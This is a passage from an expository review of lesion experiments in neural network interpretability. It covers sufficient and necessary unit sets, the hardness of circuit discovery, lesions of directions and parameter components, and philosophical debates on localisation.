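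A certificate of this kind can pass a set that does badly in some settings. Mahdavi and colleagues accepted a set if its average loss was reliably below a chosen limit and it rarely failed outright. On the worst of the 32 settings, the published circuit had a loss of 0.332, far above the limit of 0.05 that it met on average. With neuron 86 added, the worst loss was 0.004. So neuron 86 improves the model's walking but isn't necessary for it, and a search for the smallest set that passes would discard it.

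Neuron 86 can also partly replace 1167. The set {277, 617, 86} fails with an average loss limit of 0.05 but passes with a limit of 0.10. Under the looser limit, 277 and 617 belong to both sets and 1167 to only one, so single lesions in the full model should miss 1167. The measured interactions fit this. The interaction between 277 and 617 was −0.89, as expected when removing either neuron is enough to cause failure, but the others ranged from about −0.06 to −0.10. Within the 148-neuron circuit, every pair among 277, 617 and 1167 would have an interaction of about −0.9. The weaker interactions presumably come from a larger network, in which 86 could take over from 1167.

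Greedy removal was far too slow for this model because it could remove only about a dozen neurons in 400 tests. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore began by lesioning all 4,459 candidates at once. When the model failed, they split the candidates into groups, discarded each group the model could work without, and split the others again. Five of seven runs ended with three interneurons after 66 to 97 tests. Three of those runs found the published set and two found {277, 617, 86}. The other two runs stalled with 319 and 4,046 neurons.

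A network may be able to lose either of two groups but not both, so the method also tests removing them together. In small artificial systems, this check never failed when the parts were additive or when a pair worked only together. It failed about three quarters of the time when parts could replace one another. These failures slow the search, but they are also a useful sign that parts can back each other up.

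When Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the task, the search returned different neurons. It kept ten interneurons for the usual rhythm score, but only four for a task that tested whether enough separate motor neurons were oscillating. Three of the four were among the ten. The researchers take this as evidence that the neurons a network needs depend on the task. That is surely true in general, but these sets are weak evidence for it. The ten include 277, 617 and 86, and in the other searches those three alone gave a slightly smaller loss (0.041) than all ten did here (0.046). The larger set therefore probably contains several superfluous neurons, and if so, part of the difference between the two sets comes from where the search happened to stop.

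Mahdavi and colleagues also propose looking for triples of units whose pairwise interactions are weak but whose joint removal causes a large loss. They report none, and treat the existence of such triples as a prediction to test. Any three units of the any-two network would qualify. In the walking model, the interaction specific to all three interneurons was small (+0.058), so pairs accounted for nearly all of the interaction.

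### Is the smallest set out of reach?

One objection to explaining a network by its conjunction sets is that they may be too hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for layered networks of ordinary units, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most a given size can reproduce the network's output on a single input. Unless P = NP, no method can do this for every network in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. If the set has to reproduce the output on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still. Finding small cut sets is also NP-complete. These problems are no easier for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a set close to the smallest size.

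An example with friendships shows why the smallest sufficient set is hard to find. Suppose a network has one unit for each person in a town and one for each friendship. A friendship unit is active only if the units for both friends are, and the output fires when at least 45 friendship units are active. Nine people can have at most 36 friendships among themselves, and ten can have at most 45. So the output can fire with only 55 of these units intact if, and only if, the town contains ten people who are all friends with one another. Finding such a group is a classic hard problem, so finding the smallest sufficient set must be at least as hard.

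A conjunction set must contain no superfluous units, but it need not be the smallest sufficient set in the network. If adding units to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, greedy removal finds a conjunction set with one test per unit, or 4,459 tests for the fly model. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a conjunction set of any size when this condition fails. Their hardness results count more against a claim to have found the smallest mechanism than against a claim to have found one that suffices.

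They also offer an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one unit it cannot work without. To find one, the experimenter lists the units in any order and lesions the first half. If the network still works, the experimenter lesions more of the list in the next test, and if it fails, less. The whole network works and the empty one does not, so somewhere along the list there must be a unit whose loss makes the network fail. Halving the range each time finds such a unit among 1,024 in ten tests. But the circuit may also contain any number of idle units.

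Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods, which remove components one at a time when the effect is small, are very good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why the circuits often contain superfluous parts and why results vary so much between tasks. The hardness results all concern the worst case, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. For a single input, researchers can at least use the well-developed software for logical satisfiability problems.

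### One circuit among many

Another objection is that a network may have far too many conjunction sets. A network of 20 units that needs any ten of them has 184,756 such sets. If someone finds one and presents it as *the* circuit, which set they found depends mostly on the order in which the search tested the units. Adolfi and colleagues show that even counting the sufficient sets is intractable in general.

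The sets can also suggest different mechanisms. Hadad and colleagues illustrate their kinds of minimality with a six-unit network that receives two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has to output x₂. The output unit applies exclusive-or to all six units, so it fires if an odd number of them are active.

| Units | Activity |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | Always 0 |

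One sufficient set is {v₁}, which copies x₂. Another is {v₂, v₄}, which recovers x₂ by combining x₁ with "x₁ XOR x₂". Since v₃ can replace v₂ and v₅ can replace v₄, there are four such pairs, making five conjunction sets in total.

The intact network's answer can be attributed either to v₁ alone or to v₂ and v₄ together. v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, which leaves v₁ to produce the answer, but v₁, v₃ and v₅ also cancel one another, which leaves v₂ and v₄. Nothing about the intact network favours one description over the other. Researchers who locate a circuit before interpreting it could reach either conclusion, depending on where their search ended, and both circuits would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

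An investigator can report which units appear in all the sets found, which appear in some, and which in none, rather than rest a claim on a single set. If a short rule such as "any ten of the twenty" generates the sets, the rule is a better description than any one of them. Cut sets also help because each one overlaps with every sufficient set, so lesioning it must break the behaviour, however many backups the network has. Adolfi and colleagues use this overlap to formally define a "necessary circuit".

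The size of a sufficient set can depend as much on the loss allowed as on the search method. In a model of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, Mahdavi and colleagues always kept 18,752 sensory and motor neurons. With a limit of 0.05 on the loss, the best set they found had 113,578 neurons. With a limit of 0.5, it had 18,845, just 93 more than the fixed ones. Those 93 were well chosen, since adding 788 random neurons instead left the average loss at 0.746, the same as adding none. But the 18,845-neuron set still lost 46% of the response, so it is sufficient only by a generous standard, and the number of neurons this task needs depends on the standard chosen.

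### A set can work differently on its own

An experimenter shows that a set of units is sufficient by lesioning almost everything else, but the set may then do something it never does in the intact network. Suppose unit p performs a task and suppresses unit b, which takes over only if p is lost. The conjunction sets are {p} and {b}. Both are correct, and in this network adding units never impairs performance, but {b} describes a reserve ability rather than how the intact network does the task.

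A search for sufficient sets can also leave out units that are active in the intact network. A conjunction set cannot include a unit that only lowers the score, because the set would still pass without it. GPT-2's negative name movers affect how strongly the model favours the right name, but a search for heads that can do the task would discard them. This happens less if the experimenter requires the set to match the intact model's output rather than just score at least as well.

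The values that replace lesioned units can make a set look sufficient when it is not. Hadad and colleagues measured how often this happens in four small image classifiers. They used greedy removal to find circuits that matched the whole network when the units outside them were held at zero or at their means. Then they let those outside units take any values that slightly altered pictures could produce. Depending on the classifier and the replacement value, 33% to 63% of the circuits still matched the network for all these values.

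They then required the match to hold over the whole range from the start, and used verification software to prove that it did. All the resulting circuits passed, and they were about the same size as the others. For handwritten digits they were slightly smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 20 for zero replacement and 19 for mean replacement. So the unreliable circuits had failed because they contained the wrong units, not because they had too few. The method took about 12 minutes per circuit instead of a fraction of a second, and it does not yet scale to large language models.

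This stricter test can also ensure that adding units to a working circuit never stops it working. If a circuit works whatever values the outside units take, adding one of those units to the circuit only restricts that unit to some of the values the circuit already worked with. The proof requires that any combination of permitted values is also permitted. The activity of a real network rarely meets this condition, as Grant and colleagues' disc of activities showed, so an experimenter who wants the guarantee has to require the circuit to work with some unrealistic combinations too.

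A simpler check is to compare each member's activity when the set is isolated with its activity in the intact network on the same inputs. Unit b in the example above would fail this check. Another is to look for the cut sets separately. Small cut sets are more trustworthy in this respect because the experimenter finds them with most of the network still running. If the conjunction sets and cut sets do not determine each other, some units must be interfering with others. GPT-2 would probably fail this second check, since the heads outside its indirect-object circuit impair performance once the circuit is lesioned.

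### When only the whole network is enough

If a network needs all its units, its only conjunction set is the whole network. Identifying that set explains almost nothing about how the network works, although conjunction sets were supposed to replace single units for exactly this kind of fully irreducible network.

The result still rules out backups and idle units, which single lesions cannot do as directly in networks where extra units can hurt performance. But the all-four network could be a chain in which each unit transforms the previous unit's output, or four detectors whose signals the output unit adds together, and the conjunction set would be the same for both. Membership in the set shows that a unit takes part, but the investigator needs other evidence to find out what it contributes.

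A network can be irreducible to single units and still have small conjunction sets. In the network that needs "(a and b) or (c and d)", for example, each set has only two members. Experiments would have to establish how often trained networks are closer to this network than to the one that needs all four units.

One of Mahdavi and colleagues' simulations gave evidence against small sets. A model of part of the fly's nerve cord with 2,488 neurons lost 0.490 of its response when 276 neurons chosen by the search were removed, and 0.502 when 276 were removed at random. Smaller lesions showed the same pattern. As in Lashley's account of his rats, the damage depended on how much was removed and hardly at all on which parts. But this model had only excitatory neurons, and Mahdavi and colleagues think that is why its response declined so smoothly. When they added inhibition, the command and motor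 neurons, which the search could not remove, reproduced about 95% of the response alone, leaving almost nothing for a search to find. They recommend that anyone who reports a small sufficient set also report how well such fixed parts perform alone.

Some evidence from language models is more encouraging. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in MLP blocks give circuits as sparse as those made from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express a model's activity in more interpretable terms. Many researchers had turned to such features because they expected single neurons to be too entangled to serve as parts. The finding suggests that an explanation in terms of neurons need not always involve most of the model, although a sparse circuit is not necessarily a conjunction set, since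 it may include superfluous neurons or miss backups.

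## Lesioning directions and parameter components instead of units

Two functions can be completely separate in a network even if every unit serves both of them. In a layer of two units with activities a and b, for example, function A might depend only on p = (a + b)/√2 and function B only on q = (a − b)/√2.

Setting a to zero leaves function A with b/√2 = (p − q)/2 and function B with −b/√2 = (q − p)/2. Each function keeps half of its own signal, minus half of the other's.

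An experimenter can also lesion a direction in the space of the two activities. Subtracting p/√2 from both activities removes p, so function A receives nothing. Function B still receives q, because subtracting the same amount from a and b does not change their difference.

Suppose each function must report the sign of its signal. Suppose also that p and q vary independently over the same range, and that each is positive as often as negative. When a is lesioned, function A reports the sign of p − q. This is always correct when p and q have opposite signs and correct half the time when they have the same sign, so function A is correct 75% of the time.

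| Lesion | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Unit a, or unit b | 75% | 75% |
| Both units | 50% | 50% |
| Direction of p | 50% | 100% |
| Direction of q | 100% | 50% |

Lesion effects in this network are additive, since removing either unit lowers each function's accuracy by 25 points whether or not the other unit is intact. But someone who lesioned only units would find both functions spread evenly over the layer and miss the double dissociation.

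### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this idea into a series of tests. They multiply the activity h of a layer by a matrix Q and divide the resulting numbers into three groups:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

To lesion the part for function A, they set z_A to zero and use the inverse of Q to convert the result back into unit activities. The tests differ in which matrices they allow:

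- *Unit-level modularity* allows Q only to reorder the units (a permutation), so z_A and z_B are separate groups of whole units.
- *Orthogonal modularity* also allows rotations, which preserve all lengths and angles. The two-unit example passes this test.
- *Linear modularity* allows any invertible matrix, as long as it does not stretch some directions too much more than others.

A network that passes one of these tests also passes the ones below it. Rotations may not be enough to separate two functions. Suppose unit a holds p + q and unit b holds q. Function A uses a − b, which is p, and function B uses b. Lesioning a destroys A and spares B, but lesioning b destroys B and also leaves A with p + q instead of p. No rotation makes both lesions clean, because the directions the two functions use are not at right angles. A linear map can use a − b and b as its coordinates. Removing the second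 coordinate then subtracts b from both units, which leaves function A with p.

For recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two simple linear readouts. One readout has to produce the answers to task A from z_A alone, and the other the answers to task B from z_B alone. The training loss is

error on task A + error on task B + a penalty that keeps Q within the permitted family.

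This rewards each part for containing enough information for its task. Saha and colleagues then lesion the chosen part by holding it at zero at every time step, using 500 new trials per task. The two stages are not wholly independent, because they saved Q at intervals during training and kept the version that scored best on a stand-in for the final measure.

That measure is the double dissociation index. A task's intended drop is the accuracy it loses when its own part is lesioned, and its collateral drop is what it loses when the other task's part is lesioned. Then

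index = smaller intended drop − larger collateral drop,

or zero if this is negative. In the two-unit example, lesioning units gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and lesioning directions gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. An index of 1 would be a perfect dissociation, but no task with two equally likely answers can exceed 0.5, since guessing is right half the time.

### Networks with no specialised units

Saha and colleagues applied the tests to networks of 256 units that had each learned eleven tasks. They compared two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus function, which is near zero for negative inputs and nearly linear for positive ones. Others used tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. About 74% of the softplus units varied mainly during one of the two tasks, compared with 30% of the tanh units.

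| Parts | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units grouped by their activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks therefore contain separable parts for the two tasks, although almost no dissociation appears between groups of units. The search for Q is imperfect, because in the softplus column the best linear map it found scores lower than the best rotation, even though every rotation is also a permitted linear map. The search may also have missed a grouping of tanh units that scores higher than 0.08, but the gap between 0.08 and 0.37 is large.

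In a second experiment, ten tanh networks saw motion and colour at once and had to report one or the other, depending on a context signal. Neither units nor rotations produced a dissociation, whether each part had 2 directions or 50. Linear maps did:

| Part lesioned | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
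| The rest | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. That is fairly high, because the index could not exceed about 0.37 here without pushing accuracy below chance. But lesioning the rest of the space lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the motion and colour parts do not contain everything needed for the tasks.

An experimenter has to lesion a direction to find out whether the network uses it. In the same networks, the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion accounted for 77% of its variation, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

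### Separate information in images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also report modularity in vision and language models. Their abstract calls these results dissociations under ablation, but in these experiments they measured what information each part contains and did not lesion any part.

For vision, they used Swin-Base, an image classifier. They combined photographs with the styles of paintings, then trained Q to give pictures with the same content similar values in one part and pictures with the same style similar values in the other. Each test picture shared its style with 99 others and its content with another 99. They found its 99 nearest neighbours according to each part and counted how many matched it in style and how many in content. The style ratio below is the share of style matches found by the style part divided by the share found by the content part. The content ratio is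 the share of content matches found by the content part divided by the share found by the style part. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Q | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

For language, they looked for one part that finds sentences with the same grammar and another that finds sentences with the same meaning. In GPT-2 XL, rotations and linear maps gave each part a clear advantage at its own task, but permutations gave neither part an advantage.

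These results are good evidence of where information lies, but a model may carry information in a separate subspace and never use it separately, as with the motion direction above. Saha and colleagues suggest the missing experiment, which is to remove the content part and see whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements remain intact.

### More features than units

Rotations and invertible maps can provide no more independent directions than the layer has units. But a network may represent many more features than that, where a feature is anything the network represents along its own direction. It can do this by letting the directions overlap, which works tolerably well if few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

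Three features in a layer of two units, for instance, can have directions 120° apart. Removing the first direction leaves each of the other two features with 75% of its strength along its own direction. No invertible map can give each of the three its own coordinate, so lesioning one feature always does some damage to the others. Superposition is compatible with modularity in Saha and colleagues' sense, because many features could overlap within the part for one function without extending into the part for another.

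Sparse autoencoders are meant for this situation. They approximate a layer's activity as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where the d's are many fixed directions and only a few of the strengths f differ from zero on any input. Subtracting fᵢdᵢ lesions feature i. Kendiukhov's experiments on Geneformer used lesions of this kind, and the effects of removing several features rarely added up, so re-expressing activity as features does not by itself make a network additive.

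Lesioning directions can reveal an effect that lesioning units misses. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, examined a 125-million-parameter language model in which some units multiply two values between 0 and 1. One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words. Lesioning it changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001, but removing the direction of that distinction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The ratio was 228 for a unit that marked sentence boundaries. Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so an experimenter who lesions units will systematically underestimate the feature's importance.

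The conclusion is plausible, but the ratios exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A layer's activity usually varies much more along some directions than others, and a random direction is likely to matter little. Comparing the feature with other directions along which activity varies just as much would be a harder test.

### Dividing the weights into components

A direction describes the state of a layer, while the weights determine what the network does with that state. Parameter decomposition divides the weights into parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply it to the whole of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

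Their components are matrices of the simplest kind. Each has a read direction v and a write direction u, and turns an input x into (v · x)u. In other words, it measures how much of x lies along v and outputs that amount along u. Training the decomposition involves five demands:

1. The components of each weight matrix, together with a small remainder, must add up to the original matrix.
2. A second network estimates how much each component matters at each word of a text, as a number g from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (necessary). The g's should be as small as possible, so that each word needs few components.
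3. Multiplying every component by some factor between its g and 1 must leave the model's output nearly unchanged. A necessary component therefore stays whole, while an unnecessary one can be present, absent or anywhere in between.
4. This must hold for random factors and also for factors that a search has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
5. Components should matter on few inputs, which discourages the method from merging unrelated mechanisms into one.

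The third demand is much stricter than requiring the model to work with all the unnecessary components removed. Two components might cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one is not. Both would count as unnecessary under the weaker test but necessary under the stricter one, because the output depends on each while the other is present.

Partly switching on the unnecessary components also rules out decompositions that reproduce the model's output without explaining it. For example, one could invent a separate component for every training text, give it weights that reproduce the model's output on that text, and treat all the others as unnecessary. This would work perfectly with the others switched off, but partly switching them on would ruin the output.

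In the notation for performance, v(S) must be the same for every set S that includes the necessary components. Hadad and colleagues' strictest circuits meet a similar requirement. Such a requirement does not remove the ambiguity that backups create. If either of two components is enough, the method can mark one as necessary and the other as unnecessary, and these requirements do not determine which.

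Bushnaq and colleagues divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. An average of 205 were necessary for each word. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. Keeping all the components and leaving out only the remainder of the weights raised it to 2.72. Random partial lesions of the unnecessary components raised it to 2.84, and removing them completely raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for counting a component as necessary. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after only 8% of its training, so the increase is not trivial.

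The worst-case lesions did much more harm. The table shows how far the lesioned model's predictions moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Steps in the search for damaging lesions | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Partly removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary components wrecks the model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to such removals would be too strict, since a thorough search can exploit small amounts of noise from thousands of idle components. They also admit that they do not know how much resistance is enough.

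The decomposition does have one clear advantage over features, which is that the number of components in use hardly depends on the number available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With extra networks similar to sparse autoencoders, trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks, the number of features used grew almost in proportion to the size of the network. A larger network can replace a single broad feature with several narrow ones, so the effect of lesioning "a feature" depends on the size the experimenter chose.

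It also suggests that attention heads are often the wrong parts to lesion. Each component that determined where the second layer attended was spread across more than one head. For example, attention to the previous word depended largely on one pair of components that spanned several heads.

Contrary to what Bushnaq and colleagues write, working on the weights only partly avoids the need to choose a replacement value for lesioned activity. Removing a component sets its output to zero, which can disturb the later layers just as zeroing a unit can. This appears to have happened in one of their own lesions, on a prompt where the model should close an angled bracket. Removing all but one of the relevant output components of the last attention layer lowered the probability of the bracket only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one destroyed the prediction, probably because, as they say,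 that component sets the typical size of the activity.

The same prompt shows that a small sufficient set can be misleading. Fourteen components predicted the bracket correctly when all the others were switched off, but failed completely when the search could switch the others partly on. A set that withstood this interference had 158 components. Lesioning the output components of the second attention layer in this larger set had no effect when the components outside the set were off. When the search controlled those outside components, the same lesion lowered the bracket's probability to 0.021, close to the 0.015 it produced in the full model.

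Whether removable components exist in larger models is an open question. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tested parameter decomposition on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b. Adding two of the training requirements from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, including the one based on lesions, made the paper's own method worse on all three of its measures. Removing them from Bushnaq and colleagues' method made the components more interpretable but slightly less diverse. The paper expresses doubt that one can obtain components that are editable in any combination. Its measures do not settle the question, because a component could be easy to remove but hard to interpret.

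### Decomposing contributions

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, keep the units but change what they measure. A unit's contribution depends on its activity and on how strongly the output responds to it. The simplest version multiplies the two:

contribution = activity × (change in output ÷ small change in activity).

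One refinement uses contributions that add up to the output score. A sparse autoencoder then finds *modes*, which are patterns of contribution that recur across many inputs.

One experiment on the image classifier ResNet-50 treated each feature map as a unit and lesioned the units with the largest weights in the modes most correlated with a class. Removing 2% of the units in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. When only the selected units were kept, the network could classify little except black widows. Modes found from activity alone required larger lesions for the same effect. Lesions were less effective in vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers.

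The lesions test necessity and sufficiency separately, so they are good evidence that these groups matter. However, Melander and colleagues calculate contributions in the intact network, so a backup can look the same as an idle unit, as in Gong and colleagues' proof.

### Can the map create the separation?

Saha and colleagues ran several controls, which showed that a free choice of linear map over 256 units does not automatically produce a dissociation. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Tasks that share their main computation also did not dissociate. For comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, for example, no linear map they tried gave an index above 0.052.

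A subtler problem is that the intervention itself can create an effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, describes how this happens when experimenters replace the activity along one direction with its value from another input. It can also happen with a lesion. Suppose unit c is 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit d determines the output but is always 0. Lesioning either unit alone does not change the output.

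Removing the direction (c + d)/√2 means subtracting half of c + d from each unit, which changes the activities from (c, 0) to (c/2, −c/2). The output now depends on c, which it did not before. An experimenter would conclude that this direction carries a signal the network uses, when the lesion has sent the signal down a path it does not normally take. Removing the direction (c − d)/√2 has the opposite effect on the output, and removing both directions has no effect. Lesioning units gives the right answer here and lesioning directions the wrong one, the reverse of the example at the start of this section.

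Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should exist in any MLP layer between two parts of a circuit that communicate through the residual stream. They found these directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

Wu and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that these effects can still be meaningful. The dispute depends on splitting a direction into the part that the next weights use and the part that they ignore. The presence of an ignored part is weak evidence that an effect is misleading. If c and d both carried the signal, the direction (c + d)/√2 would still have an ignored part, but its effect on the output would be genuine. A useful check is to drop the ignored part and repeat the intervention. In the misleading case the effect disappears, because the remaining part, d, never varies.

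The problem also arises in unmodified models doing natural tasks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that learned interventions on such models, acting mostly through attention, cause effects that the network itself does not produce. The changes need not be unusually large, since replacing activity along one direction never moves it farther than replacing all of it would. An experimenter therefore cannot rule out the problem just by checking that the altered activity has a normal size.

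Saha and colleagues' training objective offers some protection because it selects for parts that contain the answer, and not directly for parts whose removal has an effect. But they set the lesioned part to zero, and their controls do not separate the effect of losing information from the effect of inserting false information. Repeating the lesions with average or resampled values instead of zero would help separate the two.

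### Directions interact too

Of the four-unit networks discussed earlier, three (all four, any three and any two) can use the same output unit with different biases. That unit responds only to the sum a + b + c + d, a single direction. Removing this direction stops the function in each of the three networks, while removing any direction at right angles to it has no effect. Each function is therefore perfectly localised in a direction, although it cannot be reduced to individual units.

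This localisation is easy to obtain, because every artificial unit sums its weighted inputs and so responds to only one direction, given by its weights. The direction is the same in all three networks, so we cannot use it to tell how many units each one needs. A direction is more informative when it separates one function from another, as in Saha and colleagues' experiments.

Lesioning directions instead of units does not avoid the problem of backup either. In the network that needs "(a and b) or (c and d)", one intermediate unit could respond to a + b and another to c + d. Removing either direction alone would be harmless, but removing both would stop the network from working, so the experimenter would still have to lesion them together.

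Bushnaq and colleagues report one joint lesion of parameter components. Removing one component lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The effects add almost exactly in log-odds, where the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint drop is 3.22. In probability, the joint drop of 0.501 is well below the sum of the separate drops, 0.693, which can look as if the two components work only together. Additive effects in log-odds are what one would hope to see from well-chosen parts, but this is only one prompt.

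Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their method favours components with simple interactions, because components that interact heavily would be hard to remove in any combination. Their preliminary measurements suggest this, but they describe the evidence as far from definitive.

### When no direction is enough

Saha and colleagues assume in all three tests that a linear map can separate the functions, but some functions are separate in a way that no linear map can reveal. For example, suppose function A computes whether a and b have the same sign, and function B computes whether a is farther from zero than b. If a and b vary independently over the same range, each as often positive as negative, the two answers are independent.

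Removing any direction leaves all the activity on a straight line through zero, where the ratio of a to b is constant, so functions A and B each give a constant output. Every lesion of a single direction therefore destroys both functions, and the dissociation index is zero for every invertible map. Yet the functions can be altered separately, since reversing the sign of a changes only A's output, and swapping the sizes of a and b while keeping their signs changes only B's.

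A failure to find separate subspaces therefore has at least two possible explanations. The functions may share a mechanism, as the comparison tasks with and without a delay probably do, or the network may separate them nonlinearly. Saha and colleagues suggest something like nonlinear separation for the ResNet family of image classifiers, where even linear maps detected style only weakly.

Parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions about how a network represents things because it leaves the network's own nonlinear functions in place, but this leaves part of the computation unexplained. When two components feed the same unit, the unit's nonlinear function combines their effects, and dividing the weights does not divide that function. Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly one component influences another on a given prompt. They point out that the resulting graph does not describe the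 functions that connect the components, so one cannot calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

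## Whether explanation needs localised parts at all

Single units, sets of units, directions and weight components could all count as parts of a network. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think researchers should begin by looking for parts, even if a system turns out to have none with separate jobs. Others think a good explanation doesn't need such parts.

### Localisation as a first guess

Bechtel and Richardson (1993) defend localisation as a research strategy, whether or not it turns out to be true of a given system. The investigator divides an activity of the whole system into simpler functions (decomposition) and assigns each function to a component (localisation). A complex system has too many possible explanations to search without simplifying assumptions, and one useful assumption is that the activity is the sum of a few functions. If the assumption is false, the explanation will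 fail, and the way it fails can reveal what is missing.

An example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows how much work we save by assuming that parts are independent. Predicting the genetic make-up of a population with two variants of each of six genes requires tracking 6 numbers if the genes are inherited independently, but 63 if they are linked. With ten variants of each gene, the figures are 54 and 999,999.

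Research on language followed the course that Bechtel and Richardson describe. Broca connected speech with one region of the brain. In 1874 Carl Wernicke reported that damage to another region impaired language in a different way, and proposed that the two areas contribute differently. Sometimes adding another part to the explanation is not enough. Early twentieth-century biochemists described the cell's metabolism as a simple sequence of reactions, until they discovered coenzymes, which adjust the breakdown of food to the work the cell is doing. Bechtel and Richardson call a system *integrated* if its organisation helps determine what each part does, so that no one can work out a part's function by studying that part alone.

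A part in their sense can be a functional unit spread through the system. By this standard, the separate subspaces that Saha and colleagues found are localised parts, even though they share the same units.

Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, doubts that localisation is useful even as a first guess. Localisation requires parts that keep their properties in isolation, so removing a part must break its links to the others without changing what happens inside it. If interactions are strong and nonlinear, the state of almost any subsystem affects the others, and no way of dividing the system meets this condition. Schierwagen also quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who pointed out that when subsystems have evolved together, it may not be clear what the subsystems are. The same worry applies to neural networks, because training shapes all of a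 network's units together.

This is a good objection to studying parts in isolation, but Schierwagen also concludes that reverse engineering cannot explain complex cognitive systems. That conclusion depends on tying decomposability to superposition, the principle that a whole's behaviour is the sum of its parts' behaviour. The logic gates of the MOS 6502 violate this principle, yet engineers can describe the chip part by part. The network that needs "(a and b) or (c and d)" isn't additive either, but it divides into two pairs.

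Bechtel and Richardson expect some localisations to fail, so a single failure does not count against their view, though a long series of uninformative failures would. They hold that researchers can discover how decomposable a system is only by assuming that it is decomposable and seeing how well the resulting explanation fits. An investigator could propose parts from the effects of some lesions, use them to predict the effects of others, and revise the parts when the predictions fail. If no revision ever predicted the damage better than the number of units removed did, the strategy would have failed for that network. The excitatory model of the fly's nerve cord came close to this, since carefully chosen lesions did no more harm than random ones.

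### Explaining a system by its dynamics

Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that some explanations do not use localised parts at all:

1. Mechanistic explanation is defined by decomposition and localisation.
2. Systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both.
3. Therefore, either the idea of mechanistic explanation has to stretch to include these cases, or some biological explanations are not mechanistic.

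Some proposed explanations rely on the overall pattern of connections in a network and on how its activity changes over time. Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* discusses a similar argument by Rathkopf, who uses the spread of disease as an example. How fast a disease spreads depends partly on the average number of steps between any two people in a network of contacts, which is not a property of any one person. If 100 people stand in a ring and each has contact only with their two neighbours, the average is about 25 steps. Adding a few contacts across the ring would shorten the average considerably, and it would hardly matter which people had them.

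Betweenness centrality, another of Rathkopf's measures, is more local than it first appears. Researchers have used it to explain traffic patterns. It is the proportion of shortest routes that pass through a given point, so each junction has its own value, and closing a junction counts as a lesion.

Silberstein and Chemero were responding to philosophers, including Bechtel, who hold that even dynamical explanations must rest on mechanisms. Defenders of mechanism usually reply that the two kinds of explanation are complementary, so opposing localisation altogether is misguided. An equation can describe how a system behaves, while the system's parts explain why the equation holds and may supply its variables.

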